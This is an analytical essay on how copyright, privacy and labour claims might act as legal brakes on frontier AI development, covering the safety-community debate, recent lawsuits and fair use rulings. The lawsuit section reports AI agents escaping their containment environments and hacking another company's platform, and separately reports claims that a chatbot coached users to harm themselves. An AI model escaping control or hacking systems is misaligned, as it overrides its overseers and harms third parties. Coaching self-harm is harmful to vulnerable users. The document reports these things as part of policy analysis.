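# Copyright, data protection and labour claims as brakes on frontier AI development

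## How the three kinds of claim could slow the building of AI models

Copyright, data protection and labour law give authors, publishers, privacy regulators and workers legal claims against the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Legislators wrote these laws to protect creative work, privacy and pay, without AI catastrophe in mind. The laws may still act as a legal brake, meaning a law or lawsuit that slows AI development, whether or not it was meant to. People who worry about catastrophic risk disagree about whether to welcome this. Some developers and commentators already predict a drastic effect. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (U.S. Copyright Office, 2025) records warnings that requiring licences for copyrighted works would "throttle" the technology, because nobody could in practice obtain them for so much varied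 material.

### What goes into a frontier model

A developer can make a model more capable with more computing power (compute), more data or better algorithms. The industry calls this scaling. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, groups these into two methods, which are using more compute to train larger models on more data and finding algorithms that get more out of each unit of compute. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling that efficiency helps a company as much as doubling its stock of chips. Copyright and data protection affect the data directly. They affect the chips and algorithms only by costing the company money, taking up staff time or leading to an order against a finished model.

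Data enters in stages, and pretraining is the first and by far the largest. A neural network consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which start out random. A program feeds it text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more likely. In the Copyright Office's example from *Pride and Prejudice*, training raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". After enough repetitions, the weights hold grammar, facts and a good deal of general ability.

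The text comes mostly from the web. Scraped material made up 82% of the weighted training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3, according to the Copyright Office, and much of it came from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 still lists Common Crawl. A dataset that Google researchers described in 2022 also included 4 million books, which made up about a fifth of its size. Some developers have taken books from shadow libraries, websites that offer pirated copies. According to the survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), pretraining data sets both the upper limit of a model's capabilities and how efficiently the model acquires them. If that is right, a claim that removes enough of this data could lower that limit as well as delay the model.

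Post-training then turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates human-written demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare several of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model is trained to give answers that the second model rates highly (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers use for mathematics and code. In that method a computer marks the answers, for example by checking whether a proof is valid or a test passes (*Controllable AI*, 2026). People still have to set the problems, and developers pay experts to write them for difficult subjects.

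When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of all training compute, according to the research group Epoch AI in *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely heavily on post-training for reasoning and on synthetic data, which is text generated by other models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, reports about 10 trillion synthetic tokens in the pretraining data.

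This weakens a copyright claim somewhat, since a maths problem with a checkable answer is not a novelist's work, but models still depend on human writing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source" because it can reward only attempts that the model already makes. A model that never produces a correct proof gets no reward to learn from. Synthetic text is often derived from human text too. The Copyright Office notes that the developers of Microsoft's Phi-4 used human works as "seeds" for another model to rewrite.

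One training set can expose a company to all three kinds of claim. Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models on public web pages, non-public data from third parties, material from labelling services and paid contractors, conversations of users who had opted in, and data it generated itself, according to the system card quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*. Writers might have copyright claims, people described on the web pages might have data protection claims, and the contractors might have labour claims.

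### What each body of law allows

Copyright gives the owner of a work exclusive rights, chiefly the right to copy it, and training involves a lot of copying. A developer downloads works, moves them between storage systems, converts their formats, makes filtered subsets, loads the result onto faster storage and feeds it to the model in batches that are themselves temporary copies. The finished weights may also contain copies if the model has memorised a work closely enough to reproduce it. In one experiment cited by the Copyright Office, the model GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of a training set of more than 200 million documents. The legal scholars Nguyen and Porter call complaints about copying for training "input" claims, as opposed to "output" claims about what the model later produces. A company can often answer an output claim by adding a filter, but this does not resolve an input claim,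 which challenges the training itself.

In the United States, the main defence against an input claim is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken, and the effect on the work's market or value (law firm Cleary Gottlieb, *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, 2026). Under the fourth factor, some rights holders argue "market dilution", meaning that AI output harms a book's sales by flooding the market, even where it copies nothing from that book. EU law instead has a text-and-data-mining exception, which permits copying works to analyse them by computer. Rights holders can opt out by stating that their works may not be used for this purpose, except where the use is for scientific research.

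A copyright owner who wins a US case can choose statutory damages, a sum per infringed work that needs no proof of loss, as the legislative notes on Justia explain. The U.S. Code (2025) sets the range at $750 to $30,000 per work, rising to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from an unauthorised source, was part of a dataset that several developers used. If every book in it qualified, damages would total about $147 million at the ordinary minimum and $29.5 billion at the wilful maximum. Many would not qualify, because US law generally requires the owner to have registered the work in time.

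Courts can also order an infringer to stop, which is called an injunction, and can order infringing copies destroyed. A copyright owner who wins does not automatically get an injunction. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 eBay decision, a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, the owner has to show, among other things, that money would not repair the harm. An injunction can have severe consequences. In MAI v. Peak, a 1990s software case that Nguyen and Porter discuss, an injunction stopped a repair company from running a manufacturer's software and so from competing for its customers.

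Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, and data scraped from the web contains a lot of it. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for using such information. Asking everyone mentioned on the web for consent is impractical, so developers most often rely on legitimate interests. To do so, a company must have a genuine interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's own rights do not outweigh it. People can object to processing on that ground, and in some circumstances they can demand erasure. Removing one person's details from billions of trained weights is much harder than deleting a row from a database. Companies try to reduce the problem in advance. Anthropic's *Model training notice*, for instance, states that the company's web crawler stays away from password-protected pages. Regulators have the strongest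 power, since they can order a company to stop processing personal data, temporarily or permanently, without first winning a lawsuit. They can also fine it up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Labour claims and strikes can come from data workers or from workers in industries that use AI. Data workers, who are paid to label, rate, write or moderate material for AI systems, can sue for unpaid wages or argue that a firm treated them as independent contractors when they were employees entitled to a minimum wage and overtime. They can also strike, which would interrupt the supply of ratings and tasks. Workers in industries that use AI, such as film, can strike too, and their unions can negotiate collective agreements, which are contracts with employers that set pay and conditions and may limit the use of AI. But a screenwriters' agreement binds film studios and restricts how they may use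 existing models, so it affects the developer only through lost sales.

### Five routes from a claim to a slowdown

The claims can slow development most directly by depriving a developer of data. The developer may remove works from the training set after a ruling, an opt-out or an erasure request, or may get no new human ratings because the raters are on strike. The harm to the next model depends on what the developer uses instead, which may be synthetic text, paid archives or openly licensed data (works in the public domain or released by their owners for free reuse). None of these is a perfect replacement. Public-domain works tend to be old, for example, and the Copyright Office notes that this can hurt performance on modern language tasks.

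Claims can also divert money from chips to damages, licence fees, back pay and lawyers' bills. Nguyen and Porter, who side firmly with the authors, think licensing agreements are the most likely way out of the dispute. If so, this is how copyright claims would ordinarily slow development. The sums have to be large to matter at the frontier. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. A payment that would barely affect a company of that size could put a small one out of business.

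Third, the claims could delay a product. A regulator might block a launch, a court might enjoin a service, or the company's own lawyers might hold back a release in one country until the law is clearer.

An order to delete or retrain a model would slow development more. The Copyright Office sees "a strong argument" that copying a model's weights counts as copying the works it has memorised. If so, courts might be able to order the weights destroyed as infringing copies, and retraining would take chips and months that would otherwise go into the next model. Privacy cases have already led to such orders on a small scale. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete models it had built from users' pictures. Deletion works only while the company controls the weights. No court can recall the downloaded copies of Meta's openly released Llama 3,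 one version of which was downloaded more than 6 million times in a single month.

Finally, the claims may frighten investors, possibly long before any judgment. The largest developers plan infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond their current profits, so they depend on outside funding, which an open-ended liability makes more expensive. But in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which used Anthropic as its test case, Epoch AI judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. Fear of litigation would have to grow considerably before it slowed development much by deterring investors.

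### Delaying a product and delaying research

Most blocked launches do not slow frontier AI development. Progress at the frontier comes from research on the next model, and a company can lose a market for its current model without delaying that research.

A company that has to withdraw from a country may gain compute for research. Customers and researchers compete for the same chips, and Axios reported in *AI's compute wars* (2026) that Anthropic's servers could not keep up with demand. A company in that position could give its researchers the chips that had served customers in that country. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI by moving chips the opposite way, from research to serving customers, so an order that shuts out customers works against this kind of plan. In their illustrative figures, a company without limits uses 66% of its compute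 for capabilities research, while a company that has agreed to slow down uses 20% for that research and 51% for serving customers.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With labour unchanged, if blocking a product freed enough chips to raise research compute by 10%, progress would speed up by about 4%. If the lost revenue eventually cut research compute by 20%, progress would slow by about 10%. The exact exponents deserve little trust, but it is clear enough that a product ban slows research only if the lost revenue reduces research compute by more than the freed chips increase it.

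The income effect could build up over time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats spending on compute as a source of algorithmic progress, so in its model a lasting squeeze on spending would both reduce compute and slow algorithmic progress. Companies will probably protect research for as long as they can. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a second-hand summary of an interview, reports that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company keeps a minimum amount of compute for model development even when customers suffer.

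AI companies also use their models in their own research. The evaluation group METR estimated that AI accounts for 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research and development, while Tadepalli puts the share below half. On either estimate, a model that the company is banned from selling can still help its researchers build the next one. An order to delete the weights would take the model away from those researchers too, so it could slow development more than a sales ban, even if both began with the same complaint.

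### Three possibilities and the evidence for each

Claims might slow frontier AI in a way that lowers catastrophic risk, but showing this would first require evidence that a claim slowed research, for example by delaying a training run or reducing the compute used for research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as a public measure of pace, and Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company's view that compute is among the most verifiable inputs to research. Another possible measure is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve after OpenAI had published its own. Losing a lot of training text should affect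 such a curve, but damage to the reinforcement learning stage would not. There would then need to be a reason to think the slowdown made development safer, for instance that developers used the extra time for safety work and less careful rivals did not use it to catch up.

Claims might instead displace development, moving it to companies or countries they do not reach. Evidence for this would include training work or researchers moving after a ruling, or developers outside the ruling's reach catching up with those it covers. The hardware for such a move exists. OpenAI used roughly 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The remaining hardware makes a move feasible, but another developer would also need the skill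 and money to use it.

Alternatively, claims might only raise costs. In that case, payments would be small compared with compute budgets, developers would keep using disputed data under licence, and training schedules would not change. Different claims could have different results, and a fee that a large company could easily afford might drive a small one abroad.

The overall speed of development cannot show whether legal claims slow it. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders will struggle to tell whether legal claims had no effect on that pace or held back a company that would otherwise have gone even faster. The figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*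 (2026). The evaluators had unusually close access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative.

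## The arguments over using these claims to reduce catastrophic risk

In December 2022 digital artists staged a mass protest against AI art on ArtStation, a website for artists' portfolios. People who worry about AI catastrophe, loosely called the AI safety community, began to argue about whether to help them. The artists wanted to protect their work and income, but anything that made training AI harder might also delay dangerous systems. The argument has taken place mostly in essays and forum comments, which contain reasoning but very few measurements. They help identify what would have to be true for a copyright, privacy or labour claim to make the world safer.

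### A plan to fund creators' lawsuits

Remmelt Ellen, who organises AI safety projects, made the most direct case for helping claimants. In 2023 he drafted a plan for a funder to support legal action by writers and artists. He argued that new AI laws might take a year or two to pass, whereas copyright and data protection law already covered the scraping on which general-purpose models depend. Creators had filed six class actions in the United States by then. Ellen thought Europe was more promising, although he knew of no lawsuit there yet. He read EU law as forbidding commercial text and data mining that conflicts with the normal exploitation of a work. Developers would respond by citing the EU's text-and-data-mining exception.

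He hoped the suits would become a template for using other laws. Employment law could protect underpaid data workers, product safety law could address misuse, and environmental rules could restrict data centres. A commenter on the plan thought these laws were poorly targeted at catastrophic risk. A model trained with geothermal power is as dangerous as one trained with coal, and laws that act only after harm has occurred are a poor fit for a danger that might arise suddenly inside a company, before anything goes on sale. Copyright claims can start before a model harms anyone, but they don't target dangerous models either, since an author can sue over a book in the training set whether or not the finished model is dangerous.

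Ellen also distrusted rules that depend on assessing risk, because regulators must get much of their information about a model's dangers from its developer, which gives the developer influence over the rule. His examples were OpenAI's lobbying to keep its GPT models out of a "high risk" category and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which Anthropic itself judged whether the risk was low enough to continue. A commenter replied that almost nothing restricted scaling at the time, so even a rule captured by developers could hardly make things worse. Ellen answered that a weak rule could take the place of a stronger one.

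Industry lobbying has since given his worry more support. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes Leading the Future, a network of political funding groups that launched with more than $100 million to back "pro-AI" candidates and oppose others. But companies with that much money can also afford years of litigation and, if they lose, can lobby legislators to change copyright law.

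Ellen modelled the plan on the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation that sued many coal plants over whatever violations it could find, while climate legislation made little progress in Congress. The comparison makes the plan look somewhat more promising than it is, because coal plants were also losing business to cheap natural gas, whereas frontier AI companies are growing fast.

A commenter on the plan offered a similar analogy. Suppose an environmental group wants to stop a coal plant because of its carbon emissions, while nearby residents want to stop it because it would spoil their views and the site never went through proper planning. Moving the plant would satisfy only the residents. The commenter thought the environmentalists should support the residents anyway, because protests and lawsuits cost the owner money and delay the project, new sites are hard to find, and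 the owner might give up.

This works only if the owner cannot satisfy the locals cheaply. Another commenter pointed out that AI companies could satisfy most creators by paying them royalties and then go on building the same models. Ellen replied that creators want companies to ask for their consent as well as pay them. Many do, but asking for consent would slow development only if a lot of creators refused, since a developer could still train on everyone else's text. Royalties might even be worse for safety, because creators who received them would gain from further training.

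Ellen had also suggested that the most an AI company could do about a lawsuit was try not to lose it. A commenter objected that a lost case sets a precedent. In the commenter's view, Lina Khan had weakened the US Federal Trade Commission, which she headed, by bringing cases against technology companies and losing them. Ellen accepted the point and said he wanted to prepare a European case more carefully than the lawsuit over the image generator Stable Diffusion, which had made technical mistakes such as calling the model's outputs "mosaics". Anyone who funds such suits to slow AI does face this risk, because if a court of appeal held that training was fair use, developers would face less legal uncertainty than they did before anyone sued.

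Another commenter worried that "nuisance lawsuits" would convince sympathetic employees at AI companies that safety advocates were acting in bad faith, while being only a minor nuisance to the companies. Katja Grace had already answered a similar worry in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Many AI researchers consider AI dangerous (the median researcher in one survey put the chance of human extinction at 5–10%), so she saw a push for caution as cooperation with them. She added that many people outside the safety community also have a stake in the matter and could slow AI without betraying anybody. An author who sues over a pirated book would not be betraying the developer, so the objection applies mainly to safety groups that pay for the lawsuit.

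### What extra time would be worth

Grace's essay is about slowing AI in general and does not discuss copyright, but any argument for a legal brake needs something like her case that delay is useful. She begins by pointing out that delay is common. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Governments and researchers have also held back nuclear energy, human cloning and some kinds of genetic engineering. Several of these technologies would have been very valuable, so commercial pressure does not always prevent delay.

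She argues that one extra year gives the world eight billion person-years, only a tiny part of which has to go into something useful. Safety researchers would get further, relations between governments might improve, and public opinion could shift, as it did within weeks in February 2020, so one extra year might lead to more.

Many people fear that a developer who slows down will simply lose to one who doesn't. Grace built small games to show that the right choice depends on how dangerous AI is. In her basic arms race, building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Each player does better by building, whatever the other does. She then adds a chance that any building destroys everything, which costs each player ten units. If that chance is 50%, the average payoffs are as follows:

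| | The other player holds back | The other player builds |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −10 |
| You build | −1 | −6 |

The −1 comes from an even chance of gaining or losing ten, minus the cost of building. Each player now does best by copying the other. If *p* is the chance of destruction, building while the other holds back is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 45%. Building while the other builds is worth −1 − 10*p*, which beats −10 only when *p* is below 90%. So a player does best to build regardless of what the other does when *p* is below 45%, to copy the other when *p* is between 45% and 90%, and to hold back regardless when *p* is above 90%.

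Grace made up the payoffs, so the exact thresholds mean little. But in the middle range, where players copy each other, a restriction that reliably held all of them back could move them from building to waiting. A court judgment against one developer doesn't give its rivals the same reason to stop.

She also lists arguments that going fast now is safer. Safety research may be more productive when researchers can study more advanced systems, and if only a limited amount of delay is available, it might be better to save it for later. She thought these arguments could go either way. They are a particular problem for copyright and privacy claims, because the delay comes when a court or regulator reaches a decision, which could be years before or after it would do the most good.

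### Barnett's case against untargeted delay

Four days after Grace's essay, Matthew Barnett (2022), in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, agreed that extra time would be valuable but opposed allying with "neo-luddites", his term for people who wanted to restrict AI to protect workers' incomes. (He is not the Barnett cited earlier on scaling.) He objected to safety advocates campaigning for the artists' own policies on the theory that any restriction was "better than nothing", but not to their merely saying that they too favoured delay.

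Barnett pointed out that a rule restricting data leaves compute and algorithms free to grow. This can create an overhang, a stock of unused inputs that allows a sudden jump in capability once the restriction ends. Suppose a court barred a developer from training on most modern books for three years, and the developer kept buying chips and improving its algorithms. If legislators then permitted the training, the developer could apply three years' worth of new chips and methods to the books at once. Capabilities would arrive together instead of gradually, and safety researchers would have less time to study each stage.

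The size of the jump depends on how much the missing books had held the developer back. If synthetic text and licensed archives had filled most of the gap, there would be little overhang. The objection therefore matters most when the claim does slow development. Even then, a smaller jump after a long delay might be worth accepting if safety researchers used the delay well.

Barnett's main objection was that the artists' rules had the wrong target, and overhang was a secondary concern. He wanted differential development, which means speeding up safer technologies relative to more dangerous ones, instead of slowing everything. Limits on data would lead to a different kind of AI than limits on compute, and some kinds may be easier to align with their developers' intended goals. Artists choose their demands for other reasons, so their rules would favour the safer kind only by coincidence.

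Grace had taken nearly the opposite view under the heading "Obstruction doesn't need discernment". She argued that regulators who want to speed up a particular technology have to understand it, but that ignorant rules slow things down every day, usually without anyone meaning them to. She is probably right that a clumsy data rule would slow AI somewhat, but her argument leaves open Barnett's point that the rule would also change what developers build.

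In the comments on Barnett's post, a commenter called scasper argued that almost any rule that makes risky research harder or less profitable will slow it. The commenter's example was strict copyright rules for image generators, which would reduce the income of companies that also build riskier systems and could set precedents that courts later apply to other kinds of AI. Another commenter, Chris Leong, worried that the rules would slow responsible Western projects without slowing less responsible ones elsewhere.

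Vanessa Kosoy's comment is the most careful attempt to work out when a limit on data or compute would help. She imagines three thresholds of resources:

- *D* is enough to build transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale) if developers know all the key algorithms and make no attempt to align it.
- *A* is enough to build an aligned version.
- *B* is enough to produce such an AI by brute force with something like today's algorithms. Kosoy expects an AI built this way to be unaligned, because it would develop goals of its own, much as evolution produced humans who do not pursue evolution's goal.

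Kosoy guesses that *D* is below *A* and *A* is below *B*. The best limit would then lie between *A* and *B*, where it would permit aligned AI but rule out brute-force AI. A limit between *D* and *A* would be terrible, since developers could build a powerful system but not align it. A limit below *D* would delay development, but if regulators then relaxed it gradually, it would pass through the dangerous range between *D* and *A*. Kosoy thinks most restrictions on data and compute might well do more good than harm, but calls her overall conclusion uncertain. Nobody knows where the thresholds are, and a judge deciding a copyright case would not try to set a limit based on them.

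Barnett was also concerned about lock-in. If legislators passed a poor rule first, it could be hard to replace with a better one. For copyright, a system of licences poses more of this danger than a court ruling, which legislators can override. Once publishers and authors depended on income from licensing their work for training, they would have a reason to resist any safety rule that reduced it.

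Finally, he feared that restrictions on data could make AI harder to align. If Congress rewrote copyright law so that companies could train only on very permissively licensed works, a model might resemble a person from more than 95 years ago. Safety researchers could also no longer use whatever data they thought might help. In the comments, Quintin Pope agreed, arguing that language models pick up human values mainly by imitating what people write, so training on fewer people's writing would make the imitation less reliable and would be unfair to those left out.

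The critics answered that the scenario was unrealistic and the harm speculative. Scasper doubted that the US would overhaul copyright law in that way. He said a rule should be judged by whether it impedes alignment research more than it impedes risky research, and asked for a concrete story in which it would. Lauro Langosco thought any strong restriction would clearly and directly slow capabilities, while its effects on alignment were weaker and more speculative. He said alignment might suffer if developers could no longer collect data from their users, but artists were not campaigning for that. Jsevillamol expected the most useful data for alignment to be scores and direct feedback on a model's answers. Little of that is public, so stricter copyright would not affect it. He also noted that if courts enforced copyright in training data, companies might find it worthwhile to produce and sell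 carefully selected datasets, though neither side wanted to rely on this effect.

The critics have the stronger argument about alignment data as long as only some works are missing, because developers already pay people for ratings and demonstrations, which no author's copyright claim covers. Pope's worry becomes more serious if much of the human text is lost. A developer short of human writing would probably rely more on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which could make models more capable at mathematics and code while teaching them less about what people value. Nobody in the 2022 discussion had evidence on the size of this effect, and it would be hard to separate from everything else that changes between one model and the next.

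### Creators and safety advocates since 2025

*Some Thoughts on AI Art*, a post from early in the debate, ranked copyright well below unemployment and the fate of humanity, but suggested that it might be one of the first issues to bring AI into politics. Creators and safety advocates have since begun to campaign together, mostly through street protests and joint statements. In early 2026 PauseAI, which wants a pause in frontier development, and a new group called Pull the Plug organised a march past AI companies' offices in London. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak. Three picture-book authors and illustrators joined the march and complained that AI was scraping and replacing their work. PauseAI's chief executive told the crowd that people with very different concerns had all reached the same conclusion, "slow down".

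The marchers agreed even less on policy. One musician wanted the authorities to license only legitimate uses of AI, but a company could comply with such a scheme while training ever larger models. Pull the Plug wants citizens' assemblies to decide how companies develop AI.

A group that met in New Orleans in January 2026 went further and wrote down common demands. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) opens by warning of a "race to replace" humans, first as creators, counsellors and companions, then in most jobs. The institute's announcement, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), lists labour unions, faith groups and conservative media figures among those behind the declaration. One clause, reproduced on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI* by Stop the Race to Replace Humans, would prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public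 support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. Paying creators would not meet that demand. It also would not meet the demand of Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a petition led by video creators who together claim more than 300 million subscribers. The petition mentions artists who have to compete with copies of themselves, but it asks for a global slowdown through international agreements.

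These alliances are a partial answer to the objection about royalties, since the creators who sign have asked for more than money. But they are weak evidence of how creators who sue will act, because a novelist with a claim for damages can accept a settlement whatever other novelists have signed.

Opposition to data centres comes closer to the power plant analogy, because local people object to the buildings and their opposition affects computing power. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a post on a strategy forum for safety advocates, counts more than 800 American community groups that organise against data centre projects, mainly over water, electricity bills and who profits. Their opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. These sums are large even for this industry,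 but a delayed data centre may open later or in another county. The totals also cover planned construction, so they don't show how much research compute any frontier developer lost.

People on both sides have reservations about joining forces. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* complains that talk of existential risk is often "disconnected from people's material realities". Some safety advocates think that politicians will accept something as drastic as an international pause only if they understand what superintelligence would mean, and that talk of scraped artwork distracts from this. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* counters that hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, can attract only limited support.

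### A lawsuit about the danger itself

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a court to bar the companies from further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Like Ellen, they rely on an existing law, California's law against unfair business practices, but they cite the danger of the models, which the creators do not.

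The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July 2026. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped the environments meant to contain them, reached the open internet and hacked into another company's platform, and OpenAI took days to notice. The plaintiffs then quote the defendants' leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. In a filing that week, Anthropic also told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

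Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans at most mental tasks) or superintelligence
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
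- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

A copyright owner could not ask a court to forbid self-improvement on the ground that a model had copied a novel. This suit also avoids the objection about royalties, because the plaintiffs seek an order and would not accept a licence fee instead. Because they sued five leading developers at once, a win would do more than an ordinary copyright judgment to stop one company from overtaking another, at least among the defendants.

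The nonprofits' legal claim is much less certain than that of an author with a registered book and a record of the copying. No statute they rely on prohibits a company from building AGI. They argue, based partly on harm that has yet to happen, that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to public health and the enjoyment of life. They also say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat, probably to show that the companies harmed them in particular (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). A judge might accept that a past hack was unlawful and still refuse to halt most of an industry. By 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

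State governments are combining the two approaches. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children and other ChatGPT users, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. In October eight states brought suits alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. According to Claims Journal, they want financial penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. This is close to what Ellen had in mind, since the states are suing over a familiar kind of harm and asking for a remedy aimed at catastrophic risk.

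After Florida's September filing, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. A pause in training provides evidence that a blocked product launch cannot, but the timing is weak evidence that Florida's motion caused the pause. OpenAI gave safety as its reason, the judge had not ruled, and the July escape had already given the company cause to stop.

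Existing law can also make a slowdown harder. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four paying subscribers sued the companies in September 2026, after the companies' leaders publicly agreed on the need to slow development. The subscribers argue that this was an illegal agreement between competitors and that it would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. If they won, agreeing on a joint slowdown would become riskier for competitors, and this is the kind of coordination that many safety advocates want most.

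### Barnett's exception for short timelines

Writing on 26 December 2022, Barnett conceded that he might be wrong if very powerful AI was less than five years away, meaning before late December 2027. In that case there might be little to do except ally with "vaguely friendly groups" and help them pass badly designed rules, a plan he called desperate but sensible. He was somewhat more optimistic than that about the time left.

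Barnett did not define "very powerful". If systems that escape containment and hack outside companies on their own qualify, his condition was met in July 2026, more than a year before the five years ran out. AGI is a stricter test. The Irreplaceable Education Fund cites a 2025 Google DeepMind paper for the claim that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030. That could be more than five years after his post, but it is well within five years of today. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes the earlier dates easier to believe. Anyone who applies his test now should probably conclude that the remaining time is short enough to meet it.

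The exception also rested on the assumption that people who feared catastrophe would have no better option, which now looks weak. Barnett expected that, given more time, they would get chances to regulate AI explicitly because it might kill everyone, since people naturally care about human extinction. Those chances came sooner than his argument required. The nonprofits' suit and the Pro-Human declaration both name the danger openly, and the eight states want a court to restrict self-improving models. A funder with a fixed budget can now choose between these and a copyright case, so it is no longer enough for the copyright case to be better than nothing.

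Short timelines also make slow lawsuits less useful. One commenter on Ellen's plan offered to contribute if any of the cases might conclude within six to twelve months, but expected the companies to keep appealing until the outcome no longer mattered. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on AI Art* found it funny that people who expected powerful AI soon tended not to care about copyright because it would soon hardly matter, while people who expected it later thought there was time to sort it out. If Barnett's condition holds, a damages award in 2029 would come too late to gain any of the time he was worried about, so the claims most worth supporting are those that can take effect early, such as a regulator's order to stop processing data or a temporary injunction.

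## What US courts have decided about training on copyrighted work

A US court will order a developer to give up training data only if the developer's fair use defence fails. Judges have ruled on that defence in very few AI cases, and *AI Copyright* (Contreras, 2026) listed three in July 2026. Developers mostly won Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, which concerned large language models trained on books. The developer lost Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence, which concerned a legal search engine.

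The judges decided Bartz, Kadrey and Ross at summary judgment, without a trial, because they saw no real dispute over the facts that mattered. Bartz and Kadrey are rulings of a federal district court in California, and judges elsewhere are free to disagree with them. In September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled on Ross, the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. That ruling binds federal district courts in Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but not those in California and New York, where most of the suits against frontier developers are.

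The table shows which side each of the four fair use factors favoured. Judges weigh the factors together and do not simply count them.

| Factor | Bartz (training only) | Kadrey | Ross (on appeal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and character of the use | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | The authors | The authors | Ross, slightly |
| Amount taken | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
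| Effect on the market | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three authors sued Anthropic on 19 August 2024 (Chambers, *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, 2026). Anthropic had acquired some books legitimately, mostly by buying and scanning printed copies, and had downloaded pirated copies of others from shadow libraries. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup treated training on the books and keeping a library of them as separate uses, and ruled differently on each.

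Dorrell's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers* reports that Judge Alsup found the training "spectacularly" transformative. A use is transformative if it has a new purpose or character and does not merely replace the original. Alsup compared the model to an aspiring writer who learns from books in order to write something different. The authors who sued feared that the model would flood the market with competing books. Alsup answered that they might as well complain that teaching schoolchildren to write could lead to an explosion of books.

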